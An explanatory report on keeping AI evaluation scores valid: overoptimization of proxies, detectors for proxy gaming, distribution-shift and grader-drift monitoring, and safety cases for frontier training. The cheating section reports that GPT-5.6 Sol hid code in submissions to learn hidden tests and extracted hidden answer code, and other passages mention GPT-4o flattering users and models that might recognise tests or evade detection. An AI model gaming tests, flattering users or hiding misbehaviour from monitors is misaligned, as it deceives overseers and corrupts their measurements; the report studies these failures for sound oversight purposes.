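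A score can match the true values almost perfectly and still mislead an optimizer. Suppose 101 policies have true values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the score is perfect except that it swaps the values of two neighbouring policies. The average error is about 0.0002, and the rank correlation is about 0.99999. But if the optimizer always proposes replacing the better of those two policies with the worse one, every proposal raises the score and lowers the true value.

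Each of those steps loses only 0.01, so the example isn't alarming in itself. Wang and colleagues also prove that if the score is never off by more than ε for any policy, the change it shows after an update is off by at most 2ε. But developers usually know the average error, not the largest one, and optimizing for high scores tends to find the large errors.

Deployment can also change the world in which the score was measured, an effect researchers call *performative*. A support assistant that offers quick refunds may do very well on stored tickets. Once customers learn about the refunds, more may ask for them, including some with no real problem. The stored tickets can't include this reaction because the old assistant gave nobody a reason for it. Measuring the true change in value therefore requires comparing the new assistant, with customers reacting to it, to the old assistant with the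 customers it had.

Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, using simple games and driving. In two simplified forms of poker and a multi-agent game, they set up 90 decisions, each with a fixed panel of possible updates and the option of changing nothing. In 51 of the 90, no top-scoring option was also best after deployment. In a further experiment on one of the poker games, 2.5% of the updates that scored as improvements made the player worse off when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% did when opponents adapted for eight steps.

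Poker probably exaggerates the effect, since an opponent gains whatever the player loses, while most customers don't want the support assistant to fail. The figures don't measure how often a language model's updates reverse in use. But they do show that a validation can look excellent or worthless depending on how long others have to react, and a short A/B test gives them very little time.

### Evaluator stress tests

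A team might hope to detect when a model is exploiting its score without having to measure the true outcome every time. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2026), Akter, Shihab and Sharma make controlled changes to an output and measure how the score changes. If changing the format but not the meaning moves the score a lot, the high score probably came from the format.

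On 1,200 language-model outputs that people had labelled, 74.2% of the test's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 78.6% of the gaming (its recall). On 2,156 labelled episodes of reinforcement learning, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%. Warning signs reportedly appeared before quality declined.

Precision depends on how common gaming is. If half of the 1,200 outputs were gamed, the reported figures would mean that the test wrongly flags about 27% of honest outputs. If only 5% of outputs were gamed in use, the test would correctly flag about 4% of all outputs and wrongly flag about 26%, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct.

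The reinforcement learning figures need care. An earlier paper by the same researchers, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports identical precision and recall for a set of six detectors. Two of the six compare the score with the true reward, which a developer in ordinary use may not have. Shihab and colleagues also chose the detectors' thresholds by cross-validation on the same 2,156 episodes. The language-model result is therefore more relevant. It seems good enough for deciding which outputs a person should inspect, but not for certifying that a score still works.

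### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

Measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show how much can depend on detecting this kind of behaviour. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

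| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model and the same recorded attempts. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

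Here the model searched for the weakness, whereas a badly written coding benchmark can pass wrong answers by accident. This is close to the deliberate manipulation that the 2022 curves don't cover. It isn't clear how much of this behavior came from training, since METR thinks prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR had to rely on other evidence to judge the model's ability. It concluded from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

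METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling alarm rate, like a rising score, can therefore mean either that the model has improved or that it has learned to game the measure. Training against the alarms makes them another target for optimization.

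### Stopping in time or checking after every round

Developers who want to rely on early warning can point out that the overoptimization curves are smooth. If true value rises, levels off and then falls, a team that checks occasionally should see it level off before much harm is done.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran many experiments in small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of them, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization of the score increased. The paper also gives a rule, with a proof, for when to stop optimizing. The rule treats the score and the true reward as two arrows and assumes that the angle between them is at most θ. Optimization stops when the gain in score per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. If θ is 30°, the threshold is half the steepest possible gain.

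The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses reward because it has to stop optimization before *any* possible true reward within the angle θ would fall, which is usually before the actual one would. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may in the worst case do no better than unlimited optimization. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way the score was learned or from expert judgements of the true reward. The second method requires measurements of the true value, and the early-warning approach was supposed to reduce the need for those.

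The evidence behind a score becomes outdated as the model changes, which is a reason to revalidate after each round. Gao and colleagues calculate what a developer could gain by collecting new labels and training a new reward model after each round. If a reinforcement learning run of total length d is split into k equal rounds, their formula adds β d log k to the final gold score. With the coefficients used above, four rounds would raise V from 1.8 to about 4.3 over the same total distance.

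That number is surely too optimistic. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. They also say that the formula must fail if the rounds become too short. New labels don't remove ordinary selection for noise. They help only if they come from something closer to the true value than the old score, so retraining GPT-4o on more thumbs-up clicks would not have stopped it from flattering users.

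The effort revalidation takes depends heavily on which cases a team checks. With grader B, a reviewer who inspects 20 random drafts has a 2% chance of seeing one with the 10 extra points. A reviewer who inspects the winning draft from each of 20 tickets, with 1,000 drafts per ticket, will almost certainly see at least one. Teams should therefore focus on checking the outputs and updates that the optimizer selects, and also check a random sample to estimate ordinary performance.

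Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to updates. Their method runs a small number of resource-intensive evaluations on the candidates where the results are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four evaluations, the average loss from choosing a worse update than necessary was 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the evaluations were spread evenly. The benefit was very small in one of the poker games and uncertain in the multi-agent game, and two earlier driving experiments showed no clear benefit at their main evaluation limits.

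Occasional checks against the true value are probably enough for a long run with one optimizer and a score that fails gradually, without a full revalidation after every small step. The curves give much less reason for confidence when a developer changes the optimizer, when a few huge errors dominate, or when the model can search for weaknesses in the test. Grader B, for example, gives no gradual warning on any single ticket, because a draft either gets the 10 points or doesn't. In those cases it seems right to stop relying on the old validation until somebody has checked the new top-scoring outputs.

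An updated version of the 2022 experiment could test how reliable early warnings are. Researchers would optimize current models against a score using several different optimizers, collect human ratings at regular intervals, and run stress tests throughout. If warnings reliably came well before human ratings peaked, whatever the optimizer, developers could stop in time with few checks. If warnings often came after the peak, or came only for some optimizers, each new round of optimization would need its own human ratings.

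## Can the true outcome be observed once a model is in use?

Human ratings, A/B tests and audits of shipped releases all require finding out how well the model really did. Once a model is in use, this is often impossible or too slow to be useful.

Sometimes the true outcome can be observed only later. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples, where a model predicts something that hasn't happened yet. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

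The lender also sees outcomes only for the applicants it approves. Suppose its model approves 700 of 1,000 people, and 35 of the 700 default. Nobody learns how many of the other 300 would have repaid, so the lender's records are consistent with the model being wrong about anywhere from 3.5% of all applicants, if none of the 300 would have repaid, to 33.5%, if all of them would have.

Using a model can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's model correctly warns that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment prevents it in 40 of them. The hospital will then record 60 correct warnings and 40 apparent false alarms, and more effective treatment would make the model look even less accurate.

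Experts may disagree about what the outcome was. For example, no single test confirms sepsis, and doctors have used several definitions, so two careful reviewers can count different numbers of cases in the same hospital.

### Two medical cases

The Epic sepsis model illustrates how much the definition and timing of an outcome matter. Epic, which sells software for hospital records, had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in internal validation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Wong and colleagues checked 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Only about one in eight of the stays in which the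 model raised an alert involved sepsis.

In 2022, STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis prediction model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) then tested how well the model performed at different points in a patient's care. The AUC was 0.62 for scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance for scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. A hospital that counted every high score given to a patient with sepsis as a success would have missed this problem.

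In another case, the outcome was easy to observe but the wrong one. US health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The score predicted patients' future health costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

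When the researchers trained a model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They later worked with the score's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. A monitor that compared predicted with actual costs would not have detected the problem, because the score predicted cost well and people had to notice that cost was a poor proxy for need.

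### Changes in the inputs and changes in the outcome

When outcomes are missing, teams often monitor the inputs instead. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of shift, where X is the input and Y is the outcome. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes, but P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. In *concept shift*, also called concept drift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

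Suppose 20% of a support assistant's tickets are hard, it resolves 82% of all tickets, and its grader is accurate on both kinds. The table shows what happens after each of two changes.

| Change | Hard tickets | Input alarm | Marked as resolved (M) | Truly resolved (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A help page removes many easy tickets | 60% | Sounds | 66% | 66% |
| A product update makes a standard fix useless | 20% | Silent | 82% | 60% |

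The help page sets off the alarm, but the score still matches the specification because it falls by exactly as much as true resolution does. After the product update, customers write the same messages as before, but the grader keeps approving a fix that no longer works. A rival assistant that recommended the new fix would resolve more tickets but might well score lower.

Covariate shift can also make the grader's scores match the true outcome less well if the grader is less accurate on the inputs that have become more common, as in the first worked example. So an alarm about changed inputs is a reason to check some outcomes, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

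The two definitions don't cover every change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when some inputs occur in only one of the two periods. If customers start asking about a product that didn't exist last year, there is no earlier relation between such tickets and their outcomes that could have changed.

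### Estimating performance without outcomes

Some methods go further than an alarm and estimate how well a model is doing from unlabelled inputs, meaning inputs whose outcomes nobody knows. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes *importance weighting*, which takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to kinds that have become more common. In the first worked example, the share of simple tickets fell from 80% to 40%, so each old simple ticket should count 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 times and each hard one 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 times. With the grader's agreement of 95% on simple tickets and 60% on hard ones, the estimate for the new mix is

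0.8 × 0.5 × 95% + 0.2 × 3 × 60% = 74%,

which is correct, although nobody has looked at a new outcome. The method works because P(Y | X) has stayed the same. After the product update in the table, all the weights would be 1, and the estimated resolution rate would stay at 82% while the true rate fell to 60%. For a new kind of ticket, the method has no old cases to weight.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a team's model sorts tickets by topic and gets 880 of 1,000 labelled tickets right. The model made 120 errors, so the team finds the confidence level that exactly 120 of those tickets fall below. If 260 of the next 1,000 unlabelled tickets fall below that level, the estimated accuracy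 is 74%.

On a range of image and language benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It assumes that a threshold set on old data still matches the error rate on new data. This assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong. This can happen when the company has moved one kind of complaint to another department and the model still sends it to the old one.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs could determine the new accuracy only by making an assumption that fixes P(Y | X). They illustrate this by comparing covariate shift with *label shift*, in which the outcomes become more or less common but each outcome produces the same inputs as before.

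In a simpler version of their example, half the patients at a clinic have an infection. Of the infected patients, 90% have a fever, as do 30% of the others. A model that classifies everyone with a fever as infected misclassifies 20% of patients. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 78%.

- If other clinics have begun to refer their fever patients, 75% of patients with a fever are still infected, as are 12.5% of those without one. The error rate rises to 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% ≈ 22%.
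- If infection has spread to 80% of patients, the error rate falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

The model receives the same inputs in both cases. To find out whether the model has become better or worse, somebody has to test a few patients for infection or already know why more of them have a fever.

A team without current outcomes can calculate how wrong its assumption would have to be to reverse its conclusion. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses Γ for the most that concept shift might have changed the expected outcome for any input. Suppose a new assistant's resolution rate appears to be 6 points higher than the old one's. If concept shift could move that difference by up to Γ points, the true difference lies between 6 − Γ and 6 + Γ, so the new assistant is better as long as Γ is below 6. To suggest plausible values of Γ, the paper cites evidence that concept shift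 is typically no larger than covariate shift. The product update in the table would be an exception, because the tickets didn't change.

Past errors are a better guide if a team has a record of them. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues' method adjusts a new result for the gaps between stand-in and true results in past experiments. They also tested it on a classifier that estimated how many comments on 25 publications' articles were toxic. The classifier's 95% intervals overlapped with those from human labels for only 64% of the publications. Adjusting each publication's estimate for the classifier's errors at the others raised this to 96%, but widened the intervals from half the width of those from human labels to 1.3 times their width. In a set of controlled experiments with a slow outcome, the adjustment raised overlap from 68% to 100%, but made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as those from the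 true outcome. In simulations with strong concept shift, collecting more stand-in data eventually stopped narrowing the adjusted intervals, because the remaining uncertainty was about the relation between the stand-in and the outcome.

### Monitoring as cases arrive

A team that monitors a model continuously also has to avoid false alarms from repeated testing. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated streams of graded replies in which nothing had changed and ran an ordinary significance test after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

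*Anytime-valid* tests avoid this problem, and they can be understood as a form of betting. The team starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets, at fair odds, that the error rate has risen. If the rate hasn't risen, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 100 is at most 1%. The team can therefore check the stake after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 100.

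*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents an anytime-valid monitor that raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error since release exceeds an upper bound on the error before release by more than a set tolerance. This lets it ignore harmless changes. The monitor works for any kind of shift, including concept shift, but it requires the true outcomes of the cases it tracks.

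Because the monitor uses an average since release, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. The average passes 15% only after another 333 cases, and it takes still more cases to establish with statistical confidence that the average is above 15%.

Amoukou and colleagues adapted the monitor to work without outcomes. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors from its inputs, then track how often the predicted error is high. The second model doesn't have to be very good. In tests on four public datasets, it never explained more than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually at least three quarters of the cases it flagged had large errors. It found 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors, depending on its accuracy.

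To control false alarms, the method assumes that it will not wrongly flag a larger share of cases in use than it did before release. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. But the assumption doesn't ensure that the monitor detects harm, because the error predictor uses only inputs. If the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes, its predictions stay the same.

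A few true outcomes help a lot. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most cases and use a small set of true labels to correct its bias. Suppose a grader finds failures in 10% of 1,000 tickets. People check 100 others and find 18 failures where the grader finds 11. The corrected estimate is

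10% + (18% − 11%) = 17%.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues made the images shown to a classifier gradually noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images available at each step. The average error passed the allowed limit at step 600. A monitor that used both the true labels and the unlabelled images raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 800. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a similar test with a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 530.

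The machine labels therefore saved only 30 to 40 steps, and the alarm still came 160 to 220 steps late. A better labelling model helps somewhat. In the language-model test, the alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the least capable labeller. The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the machine labels are. But the method needs true labels from the same stream of cases, so it can't use outcomes that nobody will see for a year.

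Monitors that need no outcomes can also raise false alarms because of how they process the data. Some assume that, if nothing has changed, scores are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that a forecasting model's successive errors can depend on one another, and that letting the model adapt while in use can strengthen this dependence.

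There is little evidence of how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live use, and 45 had no formal evaluation. The evidence was weakest for generative AI, where it came mostly from industry publications and vendors' claims.

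### Graders that drift

For language models, a grader often supplies the missing outcome, so its accuracy needs monitoring too. As in the first worked example, a fixed grader can start to agree less with people just because the cases change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls *judge drift*. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the grader's prompt could restore performance, but the results depended on the grader's underlying model and the timing of the revisions.

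To recalibrate a grader, a team needs people to judge a random sample of replies, including some that the grader passed and no monitor flagged. For example, if a grader flags 500 of 10,000 replies as bad, people could judge 150 of the flagged replies and 150 of the others, without seeing which ones the grader flagged.

| Grader's verdict | All replies | Judged by people | Found bad | Estimated bad in total |
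|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 400 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 190 |

About 590 replies are bad (5.9%), and the grader catches 400 / 590 = 68% of them. A team that checked only flagged replies would see that the grader is usually right when it flags a reply, but would not learn that it misses almost a third of the bad ones. The estimate has to weight each group by its size, because pooling the 300 judgments would give an estimate of 41% bad replies overall.

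Three bad replies in 150 also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so the grader might catch anywhere from 42% to 91% of the bad replies. The next judgments should therefore go mostly to replies the grader passed. After revising the grader's prompt or threshold, the team should test the grader on human judgments not used in the revision.

Raw agreement is a poor way to summarise these checks when failures are rare, because two graders that pass everything agree perfectly while missing every failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 items, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but since each passes 90%, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

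*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a recalibration routine in a live product, where a language model explains recommendations and a grader screens the explanations before users see them. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, including some the grader passed, some it sent back for revision and some it dropped. The sample favours new catalogue items, where drift is most likely. The team retunes the grader if its agreement with people falls outside the range of agreement among people.

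The grader stayed within the range in every weekly sample during a large A/B test, so the team never had to retune it. But the reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that did not show up in the agreement figures, including gaps in the grading rules. The range also widens when people disagree more. This keeps hard cases from counting against the grader, but it also lets the grader drift further on those cases before anyone reacts.

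### Finding out what changed

If the score drops, the model may be worse, but the grader, the workload or the record of outcomes may also have changed. A team can check each one while holding the others as fixed as possible.

| Check | A different result suggests a change in |
|---|---|
| The current grader scores stored replies that people have already judged | The grader |
| People judge the current model's replies to stored requests | The model |
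| The team compares the mix of current requests with the old mix | The workload |
| The team asks some customers what happened and compares their answers with its records | The outcome record |

Teams can easily overlook the last row. Suppose the company moves to new ticketing software that doesn't link a customer's second message to the first. The records then show fewer repeat contacts and a higher resolution rate, although nothing has improved.

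Li developed the first check into a continuous monitor. The team keeps a fixed set of replies with human ratings, called *anchors*, and the current grader scores one of them at regular intervals. A worse product can't alter the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings changes, the grader must have changed. A second monitor watches the scores of new replies. If both monitors raise alarms at about the same time, the rule is to attribute them to the grader, because a changed grader makes the second monitor's alarm unreliable.

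Li tested the rule on rated assistant replies and on summaries, using 200 anchors and scoring one after every five new items. In one test, Li told the grader to score more strictly. The rule correctly flagged the grader in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in every run on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the rule still flagged only the grader. A team would therefore have to repair the grader and then check the product again.

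The anchors have to detect a change faster than the monitor they protect. In a test with an artificial drop in scores, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 items. When only the grader had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies, compared with none of 60 with the larger set of anchors.

Li also replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as could happen in a silent update. The new grader gave slightly higher scores on most measures. The anchors detected this in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. The rule never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product monitor checks only for falling scores. A grader that gives higher scores would be most harmful if it hid a real decline.

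Anchors are old cases, so they cannot detect the kind of drift described in *PromptOps*, where a fixed grader grades new cases badly. A team therefore needs both anchors and fresh human judgments. The human standard can also change, and Li notes that the anchors then need new ratings. The team can check for such a change by having reviewers judge some old replies again without seeing the earlier ratings.

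### Work that people cannot readily judge

These checks all rely on people who can recognise a good result. Relying on them is reasonable for support tickets, but much less so for a long mathematical argument or a security review of a million lines of code. People disagree about whether it is enough to judge such work by indirect signals, like a grader's verdicts, agreement between models or a model's confidence.

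Finding errors can be easier than doing the work. Amoukou and colleagues argue this about their error predictor, which only has to identify the kinds of case where the main model struggles. People can also judge more with help. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable language model did better than either the model alone or people without it. The researchers could tell that the help had worked because they already had the correct answers.

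The argument against relying on these signals is that somebody has to establish how each one relates to the truth, and can do so only on work that people can check. Harder work may produce different errors, and people can't tell from unlabelled work, however much they have, whether the relation has changed. Garg and colleagues identified this problem. Combining several signals helps less than it seems to if the models behind them miss the same errors. And if developers select models for good signals, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the signals miss.

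Indirect signals are probably enough when the outcome is merely delayed, as with loans, because the lender can eventually check the signals against actual repayment and correct for their errors. They can also reveal that something is wrong with work nobody can fully judge, for example when two models give contradictory proofs. But they seem too weak to certify such work as good, since models could agree because they share a mistake.

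Researchers could test the indirect signals on tasks where the truth is hard to see but can be established with effort, such as programs with deliberately hidden flaws or long proofs that software can verify. They would choose the signals in advance, use the easier tasks to estimate how often the signals miss an error, and predict the rate for harder tasks before checking the answers. They would then optimize a model against the signals and repeat the test. Accurate predictions at each new level of difficulty, before and after optimization, would be a good reason to trust the signals on tasks slightly too hard for anyone to check. If the signals missed many more errors than predicted as the tasks got harder, developers would need a direct way to verify the work before relying on it.

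## When must the check be repeated, and by whom?

A team must decide when its last check of the score against the true outcome is out of date. It can repeat the check after every material change, at fixed intervals, or when a monitored quantity crosses a limit.

### Three rules for renewing an evaluation

| Repeat the check | Failures this catches | Failures this misses |
|---|---|---|
| After every material change | Faults in updates the team knows about, before users meet them | Changes in users or the world, silent changes by a supplier, changes wrongly judged immaterial |
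| At fixed intervals | Slow drift and changes nobody noticed | Faults that come and go between checks |
| When a quantity crosses a limit | Shifts in whatever the team monitors | Failures that leave the monitored quantity unchanged |

Only a check after each change can find a fault before users do, but it has to cover everything the change affects. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audit questions about patients' records, with a policy for sending some answers to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate (72.8% and 72.5%), but to qualify for a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A hospital that replaced Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.4 and kept the same amount of review could miss its target, even though an accuracy test would show no loss.

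A repeated check also needs a rerun of the old version as a control. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites a comparison of seven models in three coding harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The median share of hard tasks that flipped between pass and fail was 13% after a change of harness and 13% when nothing had changed.

Liu and colleagues would also fix the requirements before anyone tries to meet them, and mark each one as passed, failed, unknown or not run. Requirements marked unknown or not run could not count as passed. In one of their audits, usage quotas interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, so a success rate based only on completed attempts would have left out most of them. Their procedure is a proposal, and they have not shown that it leads to better deployments.

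Checks at fixed intervals don't depend on anyone noticing a change, but they can find a fault late. If a fault starts at a random time and persists, a check every six months finds it after three months on average. Checks can also miss a temporary fault altogether. The compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 lasted almost two weeks, and a 14-day fault has about a 15% chance (14/91) of coinciding with a quarterly check.

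A simple cost model suggests how long the interval should be. Suppose a check costs c, faults arise at a rate of λ per month, and each does harm worth h per month until a check finds it. With T months between checks, the monthly cost is roughly

c/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λh)). If a check costs $5,000, a fault arises once a year and each fault costs $10,000 a month, the best interval is about three and a half months. If a fault costs twelve times as much, the best interval is one month. The model assumes that every check finds the fault, and it needs an estimate of λ that a team with a new product won't have.

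Setting a limit on a monitored quantity can speed up the response, but only to changes that the quantity measures. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the levels would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which is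 why the proposal combines perplexity with other evaluations.

None of the three rules helps if the evaluation leaves out the failure. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before release, but no test tracked sycophancy. A failure in use should therefore lead to a new test as well as another run of the old ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole task runs before it restored limited access.

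Companies combine the rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies typically include evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Combining the rules seems sensible because a scheduled review can catch changes that the company wrongly thought too small to matter.

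### Safety cases and the conditions that withdraw them

A limit is easier to choose if the developer has written down what depends on it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a *safety case* as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. The argument relies on assumptions to connect the evidence to the claim, such as "users resemble those in the test", which can become false even if the model doesn't change.

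A developer can give each assumption an *indicator*, meaning a quantity to monitor, and a limit beyond which it withdraws the claim. The support assistant shows how this works, although the claim here is about quality instead of safety. The company claims that its assistant resolves more tickets than the rival. Its evidence is that the assistant resolves 90% of simple tickets and 50% of hard ones, while the rival resolves 70% of both. If s is the share of simple tickets, the claim holds as long as

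0.9s + 0.5(1 − s) > 0.7, so s > 0.5.

The indicator is the share of simple tickets, s, and its limit follows from the argument. If the company estimates s from 400 random tickets a week, the standard error near 50% is 2.5 points. It should withdraw the claim when the sample share falls below 50% + 1.645 × 2.5 ≈ 54%. If the true share has dropped to 50%, a single week's sample has about a 95% chance of falling below this threshold.

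The company also assumes that its assistant still resolves 90% of simple tickets, which it has to check against real outcomes. At the original mix of 80% simple tickets, the claim holds until the resolution rate for simple tickets falls to 75%. But the claim can fail even when both assumptions stay within their separate limits. If 60% of tickets are simple and the assistant resolves 80% of those, it resolves only 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of all tickets, which is worse than the rival. So the company should recalculate the whole formula with its current estimates as well as monitor each limit.

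### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

OpenAI, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed on September 28, 2026 that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim that its present documents reach that standard. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work:

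1. The training team argues that three safeguards are adequate: training against misaligned behaviour, isolation of the model, and live monitoring.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
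4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new finding, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The last two steps turn assumptions into conditions for stopping. The proposal also uses evaluation awareness as an indicator. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run.

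The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore don't specify when a deployed model needs a new evaluation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside customers. These reviews happen when access expands, so something else would have to trigger a new review if a model's users changed while it stayed at the same stage.

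### Objections to safety cases

OpenAI doubts that a safety case for an AI model can be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anthropic says it is not yet obvious how to rule out some threats once a model has sophisticated strategic abilities. Such a model might also recognise the tests that supply much of the evidence in a safety case.

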